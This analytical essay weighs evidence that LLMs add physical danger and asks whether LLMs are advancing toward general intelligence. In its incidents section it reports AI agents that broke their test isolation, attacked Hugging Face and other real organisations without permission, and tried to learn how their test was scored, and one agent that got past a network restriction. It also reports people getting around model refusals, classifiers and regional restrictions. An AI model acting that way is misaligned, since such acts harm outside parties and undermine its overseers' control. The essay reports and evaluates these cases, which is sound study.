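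The models should be the newest available when the trial begins, and participants should get later ones as they appear. METR suggests repeating such trials about twice a year to keep up with new releases. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with two groups of 320 would cost about $8 million. The true figure is probably lower, since METR says most of the costs are fixed.

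Every study design has to use harmless stand-ins, because making a dangerous pathogen would be unacceptable. Hong and colleagues used a virus that doesn't cause disease and deliberately kept the tasks unconnected, so nobody carried a project from beginning to end. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Most of Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected success at these tasks to correlate strongly with the ability to construct an influenza virus, but nobody can responsibly test this. Connecting the tasks would give better evidence, but it would also leave some participants with the skills the trial was meant to measure. The organisers would have to screen participants, and might still decide to keep the steps separate and accept a less realistic test.

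## What do real incidents show?

Volunteers in a laboratory trial don't want to kill anybody. Real incidents may involve people who do, or models that act without permission, so they can show things that a trial can't. But an incident has no comparison group, and the people who know most about it may have reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet. Before counting one as evidence that LLMs are a serious physical threat, we should ask four questions:

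1. Was a model used? Chat logs answer this better than memories do.
2. Would the act have happened without it? If a textbook would have served as well, the incident shows only that violent people use popular software.
3. Did harm follow? A plan, a break-in and a death are very different outcomes.
4. Who checked? Ideally it was someone with access to the records and nothing to gain from the answer.

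An incident that fails some of these tests can still support a narrower claim. If a chatbot gives advice on a bomb that never goes off, we learn that somebody was willing to ask and that the safeguards didn't stop the chatbot from answering.

### An armed group with AI teams

Some of the most detailed evidence of an armed group using LLMs to fight comes from northeast Nigeria. In July 2026 the University of Cambridge published Antonia Juelich's study of how the jihadist movement Boko Haram uses AI. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members from both of the movement's factions, one of which belongs to Islamic State. The AI tools they named included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

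They said the group consulted these tools about explosives and captured weapons before attacks, about tactics during them, and about what had gone wrong afterwards. Foreign jihadists came to the camps to train selected commanders. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* adds that the factions set up teams of five to 20 people to question the models. When a model refused, trained members found ways around the refusal or tried a different model.

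One former member said that AI's advice had made the group's bombs more powerful. Another recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 fighters and lost 60, and said the group had since learned from AI that 20 might sometimes be enough. The second account is weak evidence that AI helped, because losing 60 fighters would make most commanders reconsider their tactics even without AI. The first is better evidence, but it still relies on one person's memory of why the explosions were bigger.

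Juelich's study doesn't measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's abilities, and HSToday says it doesn't claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International quotes a passage saying that several improvements together enabled drone attacks "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". This compares several kinds of AI help with just one kind, rather than with no AI help. Boko Haram had already been fighting and killing people without LLMs for well over a decade when the AI training began in around 2023.

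The testimony is also limited because twenty-seven people who left the group and trusted one researcher are not a random sample of its members, and some may have been repeating the same stories. The fact that members of two rival factions, trained through different contacts, described specialist AI teams is more persuasive. Graig Klein of Leiden University told France 24 in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover. Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026) summarises his view that AI makes existing tactics more effective but doesn't create new forms of terrorism.

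The sources also disagree about when the interviews took place. France 24 dates the last ones to mid-2025, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) says they took place in 2025 and 2026, but most of the AI use described in the interviews is from 2024. The companies say their safeguards have improved since then, but their models have also become much more capable, so a group that got past the safeguards today would probably get better help.

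Some former Boko Haram members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, although the group used AI for conventional ones. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle to mass-casualty weapons. Groups that depend on local people for recruits and resources risk losing that support if they kill indiscriminately, and even a willing group has to get the materials and organise the work. The case is therefore decent evidence that LLMs can contribute to attacks that kill dozens, but weak evidence about attacks that kill thousands or millions.

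Other groups seem to be moving the same way. *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that Broekaert and Webber found a significant increase in documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools in 2025. That would pass the first test, but it is weak evidence for the second. Chatbots became much more popular generally, so we would expect more plotters to use them even if they didn't help.

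### Rockets and drones

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the fullest company account of misuse. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including six cases of work related to conventional weapons. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

The Yemeni group had gone furthest towards a working weapon. It was developing a guided rocket and two longer-range missile projects, and used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours went back to Claude to work out why it had failed. Anthropic has evidence that the group had already built simulation tools that don't need Claude, but none that it ever fielded a working weapon. Anthropic didn't name the group, but The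 Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* says the details point to the Houthi movement.

In one of the Russian cases, a small freelance team was building software for a swarm of exploding drones. The design allowed a small language model on board to choose targets, including people, and to order the detonation without a human decision. The team tested its work in simulation and loaded some code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic reports no strikes and couldn't verify the team's claims of funding from Russian state bodies.

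In the remaining cases, people in China used Claude to draft plans and software for a system that intercepts torpedoes, to build software for choosing which air defences to attack first, and to collect information about microwave weapons. A procurement manager in Moscow used it to buy goods with military uses. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* describes an incident from another part of the report, in which someone linked to Iran used Claude to recommend US naval targets.

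These cases easily pass the first test, because Anthropic could read the conversations. It is harder to show that they pass the second, because the people developing weapons already had the hardware and the expertise to work on it, so Claude probably saved them time and staff. That may matter a great deal to a small group that can't hire engineers, but nobody knows whether the Yemeni group would have managed without Claude. The failed launch doesn't settle the question, since a rocket can fail because of bad software, bad fuel or a loose wire.

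### Five biologists, or five weapons programmes?

The report's five biology cases received more attention than the rockets. All five involve working scientists, and Anthropic withholds their names, institutions and countries.

1. A virologist sought help with a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but a military institute was to do the work. Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests.
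2. Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that most of their help was clerical.
3. Somebody used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. It proposed to study how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, and the classifiers didn't block it.
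4. A researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a program for designing new ones. The stated aim was to develop medicines, but some of the molecules could also cause paralysis.
5. A researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national programme, and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic established that these people used Claude and that they or their suppliers got around its regional restrictions. It inferred the rest with varying confidence. In the chikungunya case, it inferred from later research materials that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. In the bird flu case, it concluded from the labels on the data that the group probably had the virus itself. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It concludes that the cases are evidence of states of concern routinely evading its controls to do research that could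 serve good or bad ends, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

The evasion is weaker evidence of bad intent than it looks. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in these regions, so a scientist there who wants to use it for any purpose, including developing a vaccine, has to get around the restriction. Evasion is almost as probable for an innocent researcher as for a guilty one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Governments have misread secretive programmes before and raised false alarms about weapons of mass destruction. The vague progress reports in the fifth case are more suspicious, although a scientist might also be vague to keep unpublished work from competitors.

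Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That review is a better guide to what such users typically do than five cases chosen for being notable.

Press coverage made the cases look both better contained and more sinister than the report does. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) says in its headline that the company blocked misuse that could have supported biological weapons, but Claude gave some help in all five cases. Even in the chikungunya case, the operator of the platform that the virologists used was back within days of Anthropic's bans, and Claude later helped to edit the research. The toxin and venom work went ahead largely unimpeded because the classifier was not designed to stop it. CBS News also quotes Anthropic as saying that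 the cases "cannot concretely demonstrate" that anyone would use the models' abilities to develop biological weapons, but the report says this about tests of the models. Real cases could demonstrate it, although these five do not.

### When the agents did it themselves

In all the cases so far, a model helped a person do something that person wanted. From 11 to 13 July 2026, however, a large number of OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, without permission. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

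METR investigated and published its findings in August. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents at the end of July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Malicious software that Mythos 5 released ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, and the Press Trust of India reported that an agent in an OpenAI training run had got past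 a network restriction to question an outside chatbot. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have reported a physical injury from any of these incidents.

Still, they are important evidence. In 2024, Seth Baum's low estimate of takeover risk depended partly on LLMs being only tools in cyber operations, but hundreds of agents have now attacked a real target by themselves. OpenAI didn't find out that its agents were behind the attack until a week after it ended, which is a reason not to rely on developers noticing when a system gets out of hand.

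The incident with the 700 agents is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems want to harm people. Wanting to know how a test is scored is closer to the simulated cyclist's reward-seeking than to a plan to kill everyone, and many engineers would expect it as readily as Yudkowsky and Soares would. The agents also shouldn't be counted as 700 separate observations, because they were exchanging messages and one agent's bad idea could spread to the others. The Anthropic breaches are even harder to interpret, because a model in a misconfigured test may mistake a real company for part of the exercise. In that case, the breach would mainly show that the developer had failed to contain the model.

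The table applies the four tests to Boko Haram's bombs and the attack on Hugging Face. The last row includes Redwood Research, an AI safety group that also published a report on the attack.

| Test | Boko Haram's bombs | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Was a model used? | Probably. Former members of the group say so. | Yes. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. |
| Would it have happened without the model? | The bombings, yes. The bombs might have been weaker. | Almost certainly not. The agents carried it out themselves. |
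| Did harm follow? | The group's attacks kill people, but nobody has measured how many of the deaths are due to AI. | A real company suffered a break-in. Nobody has reported an injury. |
| Who checked? | One academic, with some support from a specialist elsewhere. | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research. |

People have died in the bomb cases, but it is unclear whether the model made a difference. The model clearly made the difference in the Hugging Face case, where nobody is known to have been hurt. Anyone predicting a first major AI attack should say in advance both whether it would hurt people and whether the model would make the difference.

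### What nobody has documented

There is no public evidence of an AI system starting a weapons project by itself. People chose the goal in every weapons and biology case above, including the case of the Russian drones, which a team had designed to choose their own targets. There also appears to be no documented case in which an LLM helped someone kill many people with a biological or chemical weapon, or in which an agent's break-in led to deaths.

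Some users have killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. These deaths are serious, but they provide very little evidence about mass harm.

One year without an attack is weak evidence of safety, and even several in a row are consistent with a fairly high rate of attacks. Suppose that no mass killing has relied heavily on an LLM in the four years or so since ChatGPT appeared. If such attacks happened independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in four years would be e^(−4r), which is still 5% when *r* is 0.75. Four years without an attack therefore rule out, at the usual 95% level, only a rate higher than about three every four years. Ruling out a rate above one a decade in the same way would take 30 years without an attack.

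### Why the record misleads

Most of what the public knows about misuse of a model comes from the company that sells it. Ortutay notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in the autumn, and that one of its researchers had announced his resignation over safety concerns two days before the report came out. A company in that position may want to look vigilant, to have governments put pressure on its competitors, or to make customers think its models are powerful. The most believable parts of the report are the admissions that Anthropic's product helped to write software for a rocket and that a banned operator was back within days, because no company gains much by admitting such things. But since Anthropic withholds the identities of the scientists, outsiders can't check its judgement that their work was concerning.

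The detected cases are also not a representative sample of misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company finds misuse through its detection tools, its enforcement team, outside partners and public sources, each of which will miss some kinds of users. People who state a harmful purpose are easy to catch and, as Anthropic observes, often not very sophisticated. Those who describe their work as medicine may never appear in the record. A separate Anthropic study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity included only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so it will miss short or well-hidden misuse if such misuse leaves less detail. Nobody can monitor open-weight models that people run on their own computers, either.

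Different records can therefore give opposite impressions. Anthropic says that sophisticated cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. But a study by three British universities of more than 100 million posts on cybercrime forums, described in Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools*, suggests that criminals still struggle to use AI effectively. Both could be right, because Anthropic picked out the most notable cases it had found, while the forums show what ordinary criminals tell one another. A criminal who has found a profitable method also has good reason not to post about it. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* criticizes studies of terrorism for sometimes treating extremists as quick and skilled adopters of any new technology.

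A rise in the number of reports is just as hard to interpret. If Anthropic doubled its chance of catching each misuser, it would report about twice as many cases even if misuse stayed the same. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that intelligence agencies, AI companies and independent researchers each hold part of the evidence. She proposes a centre where they could combine it. The centre would help most with the second test, because a company can see a user's conversations with its model but usually can't see what the user builds.

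Finally, the worst disasters may come with little warning. Suppose that each serious attempt at an attack succeeds with probability *p*, and that investigators detect a failed attempt with probability *d*. The chance that the first success comes before anyone has detected a failure is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

If one attempt in 200 succeeds and investigators detect one failure in ten, there is about a 5% chance that the first successful attack comes before any detected failure. Investigators would usually have many failures to learn from, as they do with crude bombs. But if a better model raised the success rate to one in five, the chance of no warning would be about 71%. So the more a model improves an attacker's odds, the less warning we should expect before the first successful attack.

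## What would show that LLMs lead to general intelligence, or that they stall?

How much future models improve an attacker's odds depends partly on how capable LLMs can become. Some people expect them to keep improving until they become artificial general intelligence (AGI), while others expect them to stall well before that. Results from 2026 are strong evidence that progress had not already stalled. They are much weaker evidence about whether LLMs will reach AGI, because most of the fastest progress was on problems with answers that a computer can check.

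### Three views that predict different things

On the more-of-the-same view, existing methods are enough to reach general intelligence with more computing power and training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that AI's growing share of AI development points to a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", but adds that this isn't inevitable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises a similar argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models are good at, so they may improve at research as suddenly as they did at mathematics.

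On the missing-part view, LLMs will keep failing at something important until someone adds a new kind of component. Yann LeCun calls LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026. He wants systems that learn how the physical world behaves by watching it and predicting what comes next. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. Others are less sure what the part is. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025, says "I dunno what's missing, but something is", and suggests memory, continuous learning, judgement or insight.

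On the levelling-off view, progress slows even as developers spend more. El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that every self-improvement experiment had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then quickly plateaued. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a milder slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and so has less room to grow.

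| View | What it predicts for 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More of the same | Broad measures keep rising, and old weaknesses shrink with ordinary training | A named weakness survives several generations of models |
| Missing part | Scores rise where models can practise, but a named weakness remains until someone adds the named part | Ordinary training removes the weakness |
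| Levelling off | Most measures slow together, despite more spending | Broad measures rise as fast as they did in 2026 |

The missing-part view is the easiest to protect from evidence, because its defenders can name a new missing part whenever a model acquires the old one. It becomes testable when someone names the weakness in advance. LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. If an LLM-based system learned a comparable physical job from 20 hours of experience, that would be strong evidence against his view.

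Marcus went further in 2022 by offering Elon Musk a $100,000 bet. He named five things that AI wouldn't be able to do in 2029: follow a film and explain what is going on, do the same for a novel, cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen, reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. He would lose if AI managed three. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published earlier that year, is much harder to score because it sets no date by which the wall should be visible. But even the bet is only about AI in general, and Marcus would lose it to a system that managed the film, the novel and the code but couldn't cook.

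### Limits that models passed and dates that they missed

ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, is the clearest recent case of a limit that didn't last. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. The Decoder reports that the record before late July was 7.8%, set by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the same standard harness.

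FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of research-level mathematics problems, took a little longer. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98%, and the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Epoch considered the set saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished strong models. The two scores aren't from quite the same test, because Epoch had corrected errors across FrontierMath in June and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Some of the early failures may therefore have been due to faulty questions, but that can't explain most of the rise from 5% to 98%.

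Several other stated limits fell as well:

- In a 2022 podcast LeCun said that a language model would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. By 2023 chatbots were answering this correctly. Knowing the answer isn't the same as being able to handle the object, but LeCun had said they wouldn't learn even that.
- Sceptics used to point out that scores on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle set, had barely moved as OpenAI's models grew. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%.
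- ARC Prize expected before launch that people would need fewer actions than AI to solve its games. Astra, in the harness that preserved its reasoning, used fewer than the median person on 96% of levels.
- *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits an earlier forecast about tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning. The forecasters had expected models to manage tasks that take a person 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their estimate for Astra is probably 15 to 40 minutes.

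Optimists have missed dates too. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. *AI 2027*, a more careful forecast published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In early 2026 the project graded its predictions for 2025. Most of the qualitative ones were on pace, but the measurable quantities had moved at only about 65% of the predicted rate, at which a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months.

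By November 2026 the same scenario looked too slow by one measure and far too fast by another. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a new METR estimate puts the acceleration of AI research several months ahead of the scenario. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Naam's comparison is harsh on the forecast, because the scenario used METR-style coding tasks and, as he acknowledges, its authors had warned that real work could be quite different. But the comparison is a good reason not to read the scenario as a forecast of what AI can do in an ordinary office.

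People who judged by the general mood did no better. Early in 2026, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours tried to explain why expectations of AGI were receding. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he says his explanation might be "the worst-timed thing I've ever published".

### What did ARC-AGI-3 test?

Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when ARC Prize used a different harness, so the lower score partly measured how well a model plays without its earlier reasoning. OpenAI had found the cause in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, and it also dropped the oldest part of the history once that history passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again every turn from its past moves and brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped history with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's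 score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Astra's results fit this explanation. In the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort it used. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. In the standard harness, Astra presumably spent some of the extra effort recovering what it had already worked out, though more effort didn't always raise its score, which was higher with no reasoning effort than with a little.

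The lower score matters to ARC Prize because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, keeping only the notes it chooses to write. Astra still falls well short of that criterion. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that the settings and the cost are public. Two models' scores should be compared only when both come from the same harness. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage broke this rule when it compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

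People can solve all the games, but the score depends on efficiency as well as success. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

Both main camps accept the harness gap and can claim it as support, because they disagree about what counts as a new component. Someone who said in 2025 that LLMs lacked memory could argue that adding memory took Astra to 99.9%. Someone who thinks existing methods are enough could answer that this "memory" is only a setting that saves and summarises text.

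They would have the same argument about world models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system in which an LLM can have a small program built to imitate each game, test the program against what the LLM has seen, and plan with it. Tycho scored 100% on the public games in July. In another setup, Astra wrote its own simulators and route planners. These results count against the claim that LLMs can't model an unfamiliar environment. They don't refute LeCun, because ARC's games are small and always respond to a move in the same way, while the world he has in mind is continuous and messy.

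Anyone who argues that LLMs are missing a part needed for general intelligence should say in advance which part, and whether a program that the LLM writes for itself would count. If the part is lasting learning, the test could be whether a system gets steadily better at an unfamiliar job over several weeks, without its developer retraining it, and keeps the improvement when the job changes slightly. Saved notes might be enough for an LLM to pass, which would mean that it wasn't really missing that part.

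ARC Prize said before launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and likelihood ratios show why. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical forecast from before GPT-5, predicts that training models to reason will make them reliable in some fixed environments but "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". ARC's games are unfamiliar, so success on them is some evidence against this forecast, but they are also closed worlds with definite solutions. If the more-of-the-same view gave an 80% chance of an Astra-like result by the end of 2026, the missing-part view 40% and the levelling-off view 5%, the result would favour more of the same over levelling off by 16 to 1, but over a missing part by only 2 to 1. FrontierMath has a similar limitation, because a program can check the answers to its problems.

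### Did real research improve as much?

The best evidence for scepticism comes from inside OpenAI. In its September report, the company sorted the tasks that researchers gave to AI agents by how long a person would have needed, and estimated how often the agents succeeded. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, noted that even on tasks under 15 minutes the agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. He estimated that they could do tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% success, and found that July's figure was no better than the average for the first seven months of the year. Benchmark scores implied much longer task lengths, about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for Astra.

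OpenAI published newer data in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Unaided success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam's later essay uses the new data and adjusts for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible, but still puts the 80% length at only about 16 minutes. He gives nine minutes for Google.

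These findings are compatible. METR estimates time horizons by fitting a curve in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length:

log odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length).

We can draw the same kind of curve through OpenAI's two figures for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the midpoints on a doubling scale).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
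|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | 2.0 times |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | 2.7 times |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

Doubling a task's length halved the agents' odds of success in March, but cut them by only a little over a third in October. The task length at which agents succeed half the time doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend on benchmarks, while the length at which they succeed 80% of the time hardly changed. Naam is right that the agents became only slightly more reliable, but they improved more than that suggests, because they now finish many more long tasks.

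A curve through two points is a rough guide, particularly when we extend it down to 16 minutes. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The improvement is smaller than it looks if researchers learned to delegate only tasks that suit the agents, and larger if they began delegating harder ones.

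The kind of task may also matter more than its length. Infobae reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run models. If an agent fails at every task of one kind, even the short ones, and those tasks make up a fifth of the work, it can never exceed 80% success overall. Its 80% time horizon would then stay near zero even if it became perfect at everything else.

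The success rate that matters depends on what the agents are used for. An agent that works through many steps unchecked, as in AISI's simulated network attack, must be very reliable at each step. An agent that succeeds half the time is still very useful to a researcher who can check its results and try again.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central finding that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI's own contribution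 explains perhaps 80% of it.

This is strong evidence that Anthropic hasn't plateaued, but weaker evidence of why. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Noahpinion describes a competing analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, in which the price of each unit of progress has risen. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly recorded acceleration came from catching up with competitors.

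OpenAI's own figures show a much smaller difference. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. By these measures, progress is steady and perhaps slightly faster than before.

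Anthropic had named a marker for this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it must take extra precautions. The policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Her reading is reasonable, but METR's interval extends well below and well above two, and Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The policy also counts a speed that Anthropic expects but hasn't observed, which leaves the company a lot of discretion.

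Some sceptical claims from 2025 now look out of date. El Louadi wrote that no leading model had ever proposed a new architectural paradigm. Infobae reports that one researcher credited OpenAI's coding agent with identifying key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released in November. Those insights fall well short of a new paradigm, and the researchers who worked on later training attributed every main idea to people. But it would be a mistake to keep citing a complete absence of such contributions.

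These results are a more direct challenge to Arvind Narayanan's form of scepticism. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the view that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects spread gradually, unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, breaks the pattern. He has named the kind of event that would change his mind, but it would help to know how large an acceleration he would count as a break.

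### A test of levelling off

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates are closer to four months. If horizons double every *T* months, they grow in a year by a factor of

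2^(12/T).

In a year, horizons grow eightfold if they double every four months, about 3.3-fold if they double every seven months, and twofold if they double every twelve months. Suppose we agree in December 2026 that the four-month trend fails if horizons grow less than fourfold by December 2027, and that progress has levelled off if they grow less than twofold. Suppose also that, because measurements are noisy, measured growth typically differs from true growth by a factor of 1.5 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale).

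| True doubling time | True growth in a year | Chance of measuring less than fourfold | Chance of measuring less than twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 times | 4% | 0.03% |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 69% | 11% |
| 12 months | 2 times | 96% | 50% |
| No growth | 1 time | over 99% | 96% |

Growth of less than fourfold would be good evidence against the four-month trend. Someone who began 70% confident in that trend and 30% confident in a twelve-month doubling time would end up about 90% confident in the slower rate. But growth would also often fall below fourfold if progress had only returned to its pre-2024 pace, which would still produce a more than tenfold increase in two years. Only growth of less than twofold would point to a plateau.

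Neither result would refute the more-of-the-same view outright, because slower progress might only delay AGI. But slower progress would refute forecasts that depend on the rapid trend. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi says that without any attempt to slow down, he would be surprised if nothing close to fully automated AI research existed by the end of 2028. A year of less than twofold growth should make him much less confident in that forecast. Eightfold growth would refute the claim that progress levelled off in 2027, but it wouldn't show that no part is missing, because METR's tasks are mostly software work that a program can score.

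METR's current tasks are too short for this test. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with them. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January table, and fourfold growth from that would be about 21 hours. The judge would need longer tasks, and would have to run the old and new models on the same ones.

Until such tasks exist, Epoch's capability index is a usable substitute. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, the fourfold line is a rise of 10 points in a year, and the twofold line is a rise of 5. Leading models gained about 14 points a year up to September 2026. The index can show whether broad progress has slowed, but not whether models can do longer tasks, because using it this way assumes that a higher score means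 a longer time horizon.

The terms should also cover deliberate slowdowns. Anthropic's chief executive has called for developers to slow down voluntarily, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the idea. If they slow down and the index rises by only 4 points, that would be weak evidence about the limits of LLMs. A fair test would be void if leading developers held back their training by an amount the terms stated in advance. It would also include unreleased models that an outside evaluator can access, because the fastest progress METR found at Anthropic was in models that the public can't use.

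### Which results bear on physical danger?

FrontierMath results provide almost no direct evidence of whether a model could help kill people. ARC-AGI-3 results are slightly more relevant, because the test requires working out rules by trial and error, which an attacker also has to do on an unfamiliar computer network. Tests of hacking or laboratory skill provide much better evidence.

Faster AI research affects danger indirectly. In 2024 Seth Baum said he would be much more worried about a takeover if LLMs were doing most of the research behind new LLMs. METR found that people still direct the work at Anthropic and that most of the acceleration comes from using models as assistants, so his condition isn't met, though it is much closer to being met than it was in 2024. Faster research also leaves evaluators less time to test each model before the next one, which is a problem even if AGI is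 decades away.

Some critics doubt that faster research would make AI much better at anything physical. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody becomes good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most jobs. This can be tested now, because if the argument is right, models should be improving quickly at mathematics and code and much more slowly at jobs where feedback is slow or missing. The robot trials give it mixed support, since Claude got far better at connecting to a robot dog within months but still couldn't push a ball in a controlled way.

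News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence* makes a related point about the atomic bomb. By one historian's calculation, the scientists' laboratory at Los Alamos accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium took 80%. Free and unlimited scientific advice would have barely reduced the total. This is reassuring about nuclear weapons but much less so about biological ones, because a pathogen can reproduce and doesn't need a factory the size of a town.

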